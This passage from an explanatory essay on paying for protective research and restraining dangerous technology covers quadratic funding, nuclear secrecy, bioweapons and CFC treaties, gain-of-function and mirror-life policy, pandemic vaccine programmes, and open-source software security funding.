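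Three projects that each raise $100 can receive very different matching amounts. In the last column, the pool contains only $6,150, half the total match under the formula, so each project gets half its match.

| Gifts | Sum of square roots | Total by the formula | Full match | Match from a pool of $6,150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gifts of $1 | 100 | $10,000 | $9,900 | $4,950 |
| 25 gifts of $4 | 50 | $2,500 | $2,400 | $1,200 |
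| 1 gift of $100 | 10 | $100 | $0 | $0 |

The formula favours broad support because a project that benefits many people suffers most from free riding. Suppose each of the 100 donors to the first project gets 2 cents of benefit from every dollar it spends. Without matching, a donor who gives another 10 cents gets back 0.2 cents. With full matching, the same 10 cents adds almost $10 to the project's budget, which is worth nearly 20 cents to the donor, more than the donation itself. However, somebody still has to fund the matching pool, and the formula gives them no reason to.

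Collusion is a serious problem. A person with $100 can open 100 fake accounts, give $1 from each and raise the match from zero to $9,900. A hundred real people can do the same by agreeing to support one another's projects. Gitcoin, a platform, has used quadratic funding since 2019 to distribute tens of millions of dollars, mostly for open-source software. It tries to verify donors' identities and has reduced the match for people who repeatedly give to the same projects, although this also penalises honest communities. The amount distributed shows that people will use the method, but not that it chooses better projects than a committee would.

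Quadratic funding can also favour popular projects, because donors support what they have heard of. A well-known app may receive more money than the obscure code that keeps it secure. Protective research has the same problem, since few members of the public could judge a method for screening DNA orders.

Under deep funding, Buterin's more recent proposal, people judge how much of a project's success it owes to other projects, which is easier than judging how valuable it is to the world. The organisers map which projects depend on which. Suppose a secure messaging app receives $1,000, and 30% of the credit for the app belongs to an encryption library. If 40% of the credit for that library belongs to a piece of mathematical software, the software's developers receive $120.

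A large map contains too many links for people to assess, so anyone may submit an AI model that estimates them all. Human jurors judge a small random sample, and the models whose estimates best match the jurors' judgements determine how the money is divided. Buterin and his colleagues began with the open-source software that Ethereum depends on, where programmers already record which code uses which.

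Biologists keep no such record, and a paper's references are a poor guide to what the research depended on. Dividing up credit also doesn't show that a project is protective. If a vaccine depended on a dangerous method that a laboratory had published, deep funding would pay that laboratory a share, unless the jurors could deduct something for the harm.

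## Historical attempts to hold back dangerous technology

Paying for protective research does not stop dangerous research. Scientists and governments have tried to stop it directly several times since 1939, by keeping discoveries secret, banning weapons, phasing out chemicals and pausing experiments. Each time, some people had to give up credit, profit or military strength without being sure that others would do the same.

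### Fission secrecy in 1939 and 1940

German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938. Leo Szilard, who had moved to New York, realised that if each split released spare neutrons, these could split more atoms in a chain reaction, and Germany might be able to build a bomb. In early 1939 he asked other physicists not to publish research on these neutrons. He needed the agreement of his colleagues at Columbia University, several British physicists and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, and he could offer them nothing in return.

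Enrico Fermi, at Columbia, thought the danger was remote but went along with his colleagues, who asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold back their papers. The British were willing to cooperate, but Joliot-Curie was not. His team published evidence of the neutrons in March, and in April he replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported related work. The Columbia group then released its own papers. On 22 April the French team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission produced, and two days later two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about a possible new explosive.

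A single refusal ended the agreement. Fermi was willing to delay publishing as long as others did, as in an assurance game, but anyone who delayed risked losing credit for a major discovery.

A second attempt, in 1940, worked better. The physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee, which asked authors to withhold sensitive ones. By then the war had made the danger obvious, and Germany, Britain and occupied France were no longer publishing much on the subject, so most papers still being published were American. Journals also recorded when each withheld paper arrived, so that its author could claim credit after the war.

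One result that stayed secret was Fermi's finding that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it useful in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite in 1941, concluded that it was unsuitable and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them. But the secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

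Sandberg observes that governments could not keep the basic science of nuclear weapons secret, but they could restrict raw materials, processes and key components because building a bomb takes so much difficult engineering. He thinks political pressure did more than law to stop the weapons from spreading.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969. The United States already had nuclear weapons, and his advisers feared that weaker countries would see biological weapons as a cheap alternative to them. Nixon's decision made a treaty much easier to negotiate. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, and nearly every country has since joined. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins as weapons.

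The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. It allows work on dangerous germs for protective purposes, so whether a tank of anthrax is legal can depend on what its owner plans to do with it. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union, like the other four permanent members, could veto any action there.

The Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme as the treaty was taking effect. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that supposedly worked on civilian medicine. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

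In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments had no right to investigate. They learned much more in 1989, when a scientist from the Soviet bioweapons organisation Biopreparat defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement collapsed before foreigners could see Russia's main military laboratories. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention also spent six years negotiating an inspection system. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheaters and expose the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories.

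A country could therefore cheat undetected for almost two decades, and a country that wrongly suspected others of cheating could not discover its mistake. Most members seem to have kept their promise anyway. Sandberg credits a strong taboo and general political agreement, but thinks the risk may be growing. The treaty's own effect is hard to judge because many of its members had never wanted such weapons.

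### The Montreal Protocol

Unlike germ weapons, CFCs were in everyday use around the world by the 1980s, in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community agreed in Montreal to halve CFC use by 1998. Poorer countries had ten more years to comply.

Each country still had a reason to let the others make the cuts. The treaty dealt with this by restricting trade in CFCs, and later in products containing them, with countries that stayed out. In the earlier example of ten funders, each lost 0.7 million by contributing. Suppose ten countries face the same choice, and an outsider loses 0.15 million in trade for every member. Staying out costs a country 0.6 million when four others have joined and 0.75 million when five have, so joining becomes the better choice once there are five members. The trade rule turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance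 game, provided that members can easily replace what they bought from outsiders.

Trade restrictions alone did not persuade China and India to join, and their use of refrigerators was about to grow quickly. In 1990 members agreed to set up a fund that pays poorer countries for the extra cost of switching. It began with $160 million for three years, and donors promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since spent several billion dollars. Donor and recipient countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it.

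It also helped that a fairly small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont alone made about a quarter. It came to support international limits before the treaty, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs altogether. Substitutes were still expensive then, but the number of patents on them rose sharply after governments signed the treaty.

Some countries and companies broke the rules. Russia missed the 1996 deadline for rich countries and closed its last CFC factories only after foreign donors paid for the closures. Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and air samples from South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again. Unlike Soviet anthrax, leaking CFCs show up in the air outside a country's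 borders, so other countries can detect cheating without permission to carry out inspections.

World production of CFCs and similar chemicals has fallen by about 99%, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. No other case here combines such strong initial demand with such a large reduction.

### From Asilomar to the 2026 funding ban

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might infect laboratory workers. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments until an international meeting could discuss them. About 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk, and to keep postponing a few kinds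 of experiment.

No one is known to have violated the seven-month pause. Complying was easy, because scientists expected to resume soon and few laboratories could do the experiments. Berg's group had also chosen narrow questions that their colleagues could answer. It kept biological weapons off the agenda while the Soviet weapons programme was adopting the same techniques.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar recommendations into formal guidelines in 1976. Institutions must follow them to receive NIH support (NIH, 2026), so a laboratory that breaks them risks its funding. In 1977 a group in San Francisco worked on the insulin gene with a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet approved. The researchers destroyed the results and started again. As years passed without an accident, NIH relaxed many of the rules. In August 2026, it proposed replacing the guidelines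 with a policy that covers all biological hazards but requires less paperwork for low-risk research (NIH, 2026).

Rules on gain-of-function research, which gives a germ new abilities such as spreading more easily, have been far less stable. In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between ferrets through the air. A US advisory board asked journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind a few months later. Flu researchers agreed to pause such work. The main decisions since then are:

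| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| January 2012 | Flu researchers voluntarily pause the H5N1 work, at first for 60 days |
| Early 2013 | They end the pause, and the US government announces new rules a month later |
| October 2014 | The US government stops funding some experiments on flu, SARS and MERS |
| December 2017 | It lifts this pause and introduces case-by-case review |
| May 2024 | It announces broader rules, to take effect a year later |
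| May 2025 | President Trump orders agencies to suspend risky projects and write a new policy |
| July 2026 | The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research |

Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes the voluntary pause, which lasted about a year, as a way to give the community time. Like the Asilomar pause, it held while scientists expected it to end. But biologists never agreed on whether the experiments were worth doing, and each new policy settled the argument only temporarily. Supporters said the experiments would show which natural viruses to watch and help with vaccines, while opponents said an accident could start the pandemic the experiments were meant to prevent.

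Reason (2025) reports that NIH stopped considering new grants for dangerous gain-of-function research within two days of the president's 2025 order, and announced in June that it would suspend existing ones. The replacement policy was due in September 2025 but was not released until July 2026. NIH's director calls it the first explicit prohibition on such research (NIH, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

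*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes that can make an experiment dangerous, such as making a germ spread more easily, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. The policy bars federal funding for research that seeks or is substantially likely to produce one of these outcomes and could seriously harm society. If the outcome is only possible, an independent board must first review the project. Scientists who fail to recognise and report dangerous work may lose their federal funding for up to five years. A scientist who sees a 10% chance of making such a mistake therefore faces an expected loss of up to half a year of funding, which is a good reason to choose a different topic.

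Critics think this policy will stop useful work. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that agencies could apply it too loosely or too strictly. A spokesman for the American Society for Microbiology argues in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some are studies of antibodies. If the critics are right, the United States has delayed protective research as well as dangerous research.

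The ban also covers less than its title suggests. It does not apply to privately funded research, although universities that receive federal life-science money must report any dangerous work they do with other funds. It does not stop anyone from designing a germ on a computer. It binds other countries only where they want American grants. A later administration could withdraw it as easily as this one replaced the 2024 rules.

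### Mirror life

Proteins and DNA have a handedness, like gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of many of these molecules, and some biologists hoped to eventually assemble a whole bacterium from them.

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries, by TSL's count, warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not recognise a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not attack it either. According to JCVI, an American genomics institute, the group feared that such bacteria could spread between ecosystems and expose people, animals and plants to a permanent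 risk of infection. The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe.

Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks*, to a National Academies workshop, quotes a 1992 letter to *Science* warning that mirror life would have "built-in immunity" to attack from normal life. Hardly anyone followed this up until 2024, when a working group brought together immunologists, ecologists and people who wanted to build the organisms, several of whom gave up that goal and signed the group's warning. The Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* grant supports a series of scientist-led discussions of the threat.

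Not all biologists fully accept the warning. One immunologist quoted by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) thought the analysis should have included more on how the immune system might respond and on the many drugs that might work against mirror bacteria. The argument for waiting does not depend on who is right, because researchers can study immune responses to mirror molecules without making anything that reproduces.

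The scientists next asked funders and governments for commitments. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have said they will not fund attempts to create mirror life, or have told grantees to avoid work that would make it possible. The signatories believe nobody is now trying to build a mirror bacterium. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary pledges by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government action. In mid-2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any major international non-governmental research funders implement specific policies* (2025) asked forecasters whether a big international funder would restrict or oversee mirror research by the end of 2030, so a formal policy still seemed uncertain.

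The largest step so far came in July 2026, when the US government included the creation of mirror organisms in its ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research, in a footnote to a policy mainly about ordinary germs. According to a September 2026 article in 虎嗅网, no government has yet passed a law against mirror life, and scientists disagree about a ban at this stage. A company or private donor could still legally pay for the work.

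There is probably time to go further. In 2024, TSL estimated that the first mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an online essay published with the warning, said it was decades away unless AI or another technology sped up biology. But according to BBC Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisory board said in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built several basic mirror parts, including enzymes.

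Hardly anyone wants a mirror bacterium, but many people want mirror molecules, partly because mirror proteins last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune reactions, which could make them good drugs. A drug company would lose nothing from a ban on whole mirror organisms, but might lose a lot from a ban on tools that make large mirror proteins cheaply. Those tools would also make it easier to build a mirror cell. Governments could regulate them early, when nobody has invested much but the rules might block useful chemistry, or late, when the danger is clearer but more laboratories are close to being able to build a mirror cell. The Carnegie Endowment treats regulating these tools as a matter for further discussion.

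### When bans work

Sandberg compared a range of bans and found three conditions under which they can work:

- The technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or its use is obvious.
- Few people want it.
- One body can make and enforce the decision.

Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology in small, cheap facilities, when they have strong incentives to do so, and when many regulators, developers or customers are involved. In the 1990s the US government failed to stop the spread of strong encryption, which people can copy and send anywhere. Restrictions have worked better where one of these conditions was absent. Human reproductive cloning lacked the second, since almost nobody wanted it. An American law of 2006 avoided the third by stopping banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling websites, which kept the online gambling market small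 even though gamblers could find ways around the law.

The table applies the conditions to the cases above and to Asilomar and gain-of-function research. The 1939 and 1940 attempts at secrecy have separate rows.

| Case | Visible infrastructure? | Weak demand? | Single point of control? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | No | No, physicists wanted credit | No | Failed within three months |
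| Fission secrecy, 1940 | No | Partly, credit was only delayed | Yes, for American journals | Held in the United States |
| Biological weapons | No | Yes, for most countries | No | Most countries complied, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| CFCs | Partly, a few large producers | No, until substitutes arrived | No | Production fell by about 99% |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | No | Partly, the delay was short | No, but NIH paid for much of the work | Held |
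| Gain-of-function research | No | No | Only for federal money | Rules changed repeatedly |
| Mirror life | No | Yes, for whole organisms | No | Held so far, but nobody can build it yet |

Sandberg's conditions explain the first two rows of the table well. Fission research met none of them in 1939, and a year later a single committee achieved what Szilard's letters had not. The conditions also explain why gain-of-function policy depends so heavily on who controls the federal budget. This fit is weaker evidence for the conditions than it appears, because Sandberg had nuclear and biological weapons in mind when he wrote them, and someone else might fill in a few of the cells differently.

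The ban on CFCs worked even though people wanted them and no single body controlled them. Governments used trade restrictions in place of a central authority, and reduced demand by making it profitable to develop substitutes. A funder who wants to stop a dangerous technology might therefore start by paying for a safer way to get the same benefit. This would help little with biological weapons, because the people who want them want the harm itself.

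None of the cases fully met the condition of having visible infrastructure, which matters mainly because it lets outsiders catch cheats. But outsiders can sometimes catch them in other ways, as they did by detecting CFCs in the air.

Sandberg also points out that bans affect research and commerce more than the technology itself. Most scientists work openly, want grants and try to obey the law, and companies avoid legal uncertainty. This helps explain why the Asilomar pause held without any penalties, but it is little help where the main danger is secret military programmes or criminals. He writes of his examples that "None of the bans have been watertight", and expects that somebody will eventually develop any deadly technology that is cheap and easy to make. An imperfect ban may still give people years to prepare a defence.

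### Technologies left undeveloped

Researchers have begun to collect many more cases. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looks for what its AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* page defines as technologies that someone could have expected to gain a lot from, but did not pursue because of harms that would fall on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* contains three cases that the group has investigated:

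- Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars a year by the middle of the century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has blocked even small experiments.
- Several countries have banned nuclear power or made it very expensive, at a cost of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year.
- Researchers could have tested Covid vaccines faster by deliberately infecting volunteers, but the first such trial took place only after several vaccines had been approved.

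The same page lists plausible cases that AI Impacts has not investigated, such as CFCs, airships, and the use of nuclear explosions for construction.

Rick Korzekwa draws lessons from the three studies in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. He thinks social norms can be very powerful, especially when regulations back them up. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators might not have survived the scandal. Scientists have the most influence early on. Geoengineering research was taboo until the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. The number of papers then grew more than twentyfold in two years. A taboo in a small field can therefore depend on a few prominent people, and mirror life is now in a similar position.

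Limiting the use of a technology also slows its development. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, but from about 1970 regulation and public opposition reduced construction, so engineers learned less and costs stayed high. Korzekwa adds that regulators get blamed for approving something harmful, but rarely for rejecting something good. They therefore reliably hold back technology, whether or not it is dangerous. Two of the three cases involve technologies that many people would call protective, since faster vaccine trials might have saved many thousands of lives and nuclear power could have replaced coal.

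*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, covers a wider range of cases. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radioactive poison for use in war. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage. Risk and cost ended projects to build nuclear-powered aircraft. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas counts about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more study.

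Few of these historical cases are clear examples of restraint as defined earlier, because people often abandoned a technology for reasons unrelated to danger. Soviet officials cancelled an early computer network, and conflicts of interest ended the development of French hovertrains. Maas suggests that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but poor batteries are a simpler explanation. Sandberg is also doubtful about two popular examples of successful bans, the Ottoman ban on printing and the Chinese ban on sea trade. Historians dispute how strict these bans were and how long they lasted.

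Korzekwa and Maas wrote with AI in mind, and neither is very hopeful about holding it back. Maas observes that earlier technologies were easier to abandon when they took years to build and earned nothing along the way, when one institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. Public unease about AI has probably grown since he wrote, but AI companies earn money from every new model. Korzekwa notes that two nuclear plants are about twice as risky as one, so building fewer helps. But if a single AI system could cause a global disaster, partial success like that of nuclear power's opponents would not be enough.

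### The selection problem

Maas argues that people are too pessimistic about whether restraint works because they usually start with the cases they remember. The atomic bomb, for example, is much better known than death dust, a type of radiological weapon. Technologies that nobody built get little attention in histories, and some left no public record at all. When historians do find an abandoned project, they may assume that it could never have worked and that its developers would otherwise have raced to build it.

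Lists of cases where dangerous technology was held back are skewed, because researchers compile them by looking for successes. A ban on something nobody wanted also counts as a success but proves very little. The 1995 treaty against blinding laser weapons is one of the few that banned a weapon before anyone used it in battle, but Sandberg notes that military interest in such lasers appears to be low. Armies have since developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors, which the treaty may not cover.

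The two errors can be large. Suppose people consider 100 dangerous technologies, build 60 and abandon 40. If historians remember 50 of those built but only 10 of those abandoned, restraint seems to have worked in 10 cases out of 60, or 17%, when the true figure is 40%. But suppose also that nobody really wanted 30 of the 40 abandoned technologies. Then restraint stopped only 10 of the 70 technologies that people really wanted, or 14%.

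Korzekwa's greatest doubt about his own cases is whether anyone was strongly tempted. In some cases, the actors who held back gave up far less than the total benefit at stake. Geoengineering could be worth trillions to the world, but no company or government would receive most of that. Pfizer might have saved many lives by getting its vaccine approved two months earlier, but it would not have earned much more, because demand would have been about the same.

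Nuclear weapons allow a fairer count, since historians have looked for failed and abandoned programmes as well as successful ones. Maas counts between 31 and 38 programmes that countries started or considered. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so between 71% and 76% of the programmes ended without a lasting arsenal, a much higher share than the nine well-known cases would suggest. Some of the countries that stopped had barely begun, and others gave up under pressure from an ally that promised to protect them, so the figure does not measure voluntary restraint.

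Researchers could reduce the selection problem by choosing cases before they know the outcome. They might list every weapon that military planners in 1960 expected to be decisive, or every technology a government once budgeted for, and then find out what happened to each. Neither AI Impacts nor Maas has done this, so nobody can yet say how often restraint succeeds when people badly want the technology.

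## Historical programmes to build protective technology

Unlike a ban, which requires people to stop an activity, a protective programme requires them to keep funding one, often for decades and long after news coverage of the last disaster has ended. American pandemic defence, open-source software security and encryption that can withstand quantum computers show how well governments and companies have sustained such funding.

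### American pandemic defence

The anthrax letters of 2001 exposed how few treatments the United States had against a biological attack. Companies had little reason to develop more, because the diseases such an attack would cause are so rare that a new treatment would not repay the millions it cost (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Congress responded in 2004 with the Project BioShield Act, which the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* (2011) describes as encouraging private companies and giving the government a new way to buy what they developed.

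Congress had already set aside $5.6 billion to last until 2013. According to *Project BioShield Funding*, officials could commit at most $3.4 billion of it in the first five years, and could buy a product once they judged that companies could feasibly make it to a licensable standard. This was almost purely pull funding, since companies were generally paid only on delivery.

The biggest early contract showed the weakness of that arrangement. In 2004 VaxGen, a small Californian company, agreed to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $877 million. The company ran into technical problems, and the government cancelled the contract in 2006 without receiving any vaccine. Large drug companies mostly stayed away. In December 2006 Congress therefore created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which can pay for development in advance, and allowed BioShield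 to make partial payments at milestones. Congress later moved more than $1 billion of the reserve to other health programmes, including BARDA's own research.

When the reserve ran out, Congress authorised another $2.8 billion for 2014 to 2018, according to ASPR, the federal preparedness office. Both sums average $560 million a year, but the reserve had already been provided, whereas an authorisation only permits Congress to provide money in later budgets. Congress provided about $255 million in each of 2014 and 2015, less than half the planned average. Funding then recovered, reaching $825 million in 2024. BioShield's support has weakened at times over twenty years but has never collapsed. The programme helped to pay for a smallpox vaccine that doctors also used against mpox in 2022.

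Covid brought in far more money. Operation Warp Speed, which began in May 2020, grew to about $18 billion. It backed six vaccines that used three different technologies, and paid companies to start manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Moderna received research money as well as a purchase contract, while Pfizer received only a promise to buy its first 100 million doses for $1.95 billion. Regulators authorised both vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Warp Speed still missed its target of 300 million doses by January 2021. Companies had released about 64 million by then.

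Earlier spending made some of this speed possible. Both vaccines use mRNA, which causes the body to make a fragment of the virus that the immune system learns to recognise. BARDA had been funding Moderna's work on an mRNA vaccine against Zika since 2016.

Political interest in pandemic preparedness faded before the pandemic ended. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years on faster vaccines, better tests and early warning. More than a thousand Americans a day were dying of Covid at the time, but Congress never funded the plan. Congress had already spent trillions on Covid, and some members objected to any further request that mentioned it. This fits poorly with the simple explanation that voters forget disasters once they are over.

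### The end of federal mRNA projects

In 2025 the government began dismantling part of what it had built. The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts* reports that in May the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revoked Moderna's nearly $600 million contract to develop a bird flu vaccine. On 5 August HHS (2025) announced that it was winding down BARDA's mRNA vaccine development.

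The August decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. HHS would start no new mRNA projects, but some contracts in their final stages could finish, according to ABC News' *RFK Jr. cancels at least $500M in mRNA vaccine funding* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025) lists terminated contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, and rejected proposals from Pfizer, Sanofi Pasteur and others. The rejected companies lost only what they had spent on applying, but they also learned how quickly a new health secretary can end support for new projects across a whole field.

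The secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., justified the decision by saying that mRNA vaccines fail to protect effectively against infections such as Covid and flu, and that the money would go to safer and broader kinds of vaccine. He was partly right about infection, since protection against catching Covid fades within months. But the vaccines greatly reduced deaths, and the main reason to keep mRNA technology ready for a new pandemic is that scientists can redesign the vaccines within days. Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist quoted in AJMC's *RFK Jr Axes $500 Million in Funding for mRNA Vaccine Development* (2025), called the decision "just wrong" and said it could leave the country vulnerable. Another specialist, Peter Hotez, warned that the federal government might no longer reliably drive biomedical innovation.

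Kennedy remembered mRNA vaccines and disapproved of them, so forgetfulness cannot explain the cancellation. The government and its critics disagreed about whether the vaccines were protective, as people do about missile shields and AI alignment research. A law requiring an agency to prepare for pandemics does little to settle such a dispute, because the agency's head can claim to be preparing in a better way.

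The United States entered 2026 with a biodefence agency and a budget, but no new federal projects on the type of vaccine that companies can design fastest. In January it also left the World Health Organization. Moderna's bird flu vaccine survived because an international coalition based in Oslo agreed in December 2025 to pay up to $54 million towards its final trial.

### CEPI and the 100-day goal

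Several governments, the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in 2017 with $460 million, after an Ebola epidemic in West Africa had killed more than 11,000 people while promising vaccines remained untested. CEPI funds research on vaccines that have little commercial market. Because it has many donors, no single minister can close it.

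CEPI's central aim is to have vaccines, drugs and tests ready for approval within 100 days of identifying a new threat. The first Covid vaccine took 326 days. G7 and G20 leaders have endorsed this aim, known as the 100 Days Mission. CEPI hopes to save time by doing much of the work in advance, for example by developing a vaccine against one virus in a family so that scientists can quickly adapt it to the others.

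A 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo showed how far away the 100-day goal still was. Scientists had identified the Bundibugyo virus, which caused the outbreak, in 2007, but the licensed Ebola vaccine targets a different species. By 13 September, doctors had confirmed more than 7,200 cases and over 3,500 deaths, and there was still no licensed vaccine for Bundibugyo, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling for Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The Congolese authorities had issued 122 situation reports by then, which suggests that the 100 days had passed.

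CEPI was supporting five candidate vaccines by late August. CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026) announced up to $16.5 million for the fifth, which researchers had not yet tested in people. This candidate uses a weakened virus similar to the one in the smallpox and mpox vaccine that BioShield helped to fund, so money spent on one danger can help against another years later. CEPI's earlier investments may well have speeded up the response, but they had not produced a vaccine against a virus that scientists had known about for nineteen years.

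CEPI's funding is limited even though it has many donors. In 2022 it sought $3.5 billion for a five-year plan and raised about $1.5 billion at its main pledging summit, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its next plan runs from 2027 to 2031. In September 2026 CEPI (2026) announced pledges of $240 million from Ethiopia, Norway and the United Kingdom, and said it was seeking a further $2.5 billion. Norway promised $106 million and Britain up to £100 million ($134 million), so Ethiopia's share must be very small. Britain had promised £160 million in 2022.

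The further $2.5 billion comes to $500 million a year. CEPI cites an estimate that future pandemics will cost the world more than $700 billion a year on average. If that is right, cutting those losses by 0.1 per cent would more than cover the funding. Donors know this argument and still give less than CEPI asks for, as the models of free riding predict.

### Open-source software after Heartbleed

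Anyone can use and modify open-source software for free, so companies build products on it and often leave its maintenance to volunteers. In 2014, OpenSSL, a program that encrypts web traffic, ran on a large share of the world's web servers. But the project received only about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer.

In April 2014, researchers at Google and a Finnish security company revealed a two-year-old flaw in OpenSSL that became known as Heartbleed. An attacker could send a server a few characters, claim to have sent up to 64 kilobytes, and ask for the message back. The server did not check the length, so it filled the rest of its reply with whatever was next to the message in its memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

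Within weeks of Heartbleed's disclosure, about a dozen technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Each promised $100,000 a year for three years. The total, just under $4 million, was trivial for such companies, but it paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit. The companies had relied on OpenSSL for years without contributing much. Its security had mattered just as much to them before Heartbleed, but the bug showed them how bad the problem was, and a joint fund assured each company that the others would pay too.

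The initiative did not fund every project that needed money. In 2020 the Open Source Security Foundation, which has more members and a wider remit, replaced it. In December 2021 researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a small volunteer-maintained tool that companies had built into a vast number of products. After meetings at the White House, the foundation published a two-year plan costing about $150 million, towards which companies initially pledged $30 million. Germany's government set up its own fund for open-source maintenance in 2022.

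In 2024 a Microsoft engineer noticed that logging in to a computer took half a second too long. He traced the delay to a back door in xz, a compression tool with a single overworked maintainer. An unknown attacker had spent more than two years winning that maintainer's trust. Software security depends partly on the weakest link, and ten years of industry-funded programmes had not identified xz as a weak link.

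### The contract behind the catalogue of flaws

Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has given each publicly known software flaw its own number, so defenders can tell when a company's scanner, a supplier's patch and a government warning all refer to the same flaw. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the catalogue under a contract with the US government, and organisations worldwide use it free of charge.

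On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that the contract would expire the next day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which pays for the programme, extended the contract by eleven months at the last moment. A service relied on worldwide had nearly stopped because an agency had not renewed a contract in time, not because a disaster had faded from memory or because anyone was arguing that the catalogue was useless.

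Many experts criticised the programme as a single point of failure (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA's CVE program shake-up*). Some members of its board announced a foundation to take it over, and the European Union opened its own database. More catalogues would protect against the loss of any one, but would make it less likely that everybody uses the same numbers, which is the reason for having a catalogue. It would be safer to keep one catalogue and have several governments pay for it.

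The programme's workload is also growing quickly, partly because AI now finds flaws fast. The programme had published more than 67,000 entries by mid-September 2026, and O'Flaherty reports a forecast of 96,000 for the year. It published about 8,000 in 2014, the year of Heartbleed. A flat budget therefore pays for much less work on each entry.

In September 2026 CISA published a plan to improve the CVE programme's governance and the quality of its records. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reported that experts were sceptical. They complained that the plan did not deal with how to identify software products and that CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to measure progress.

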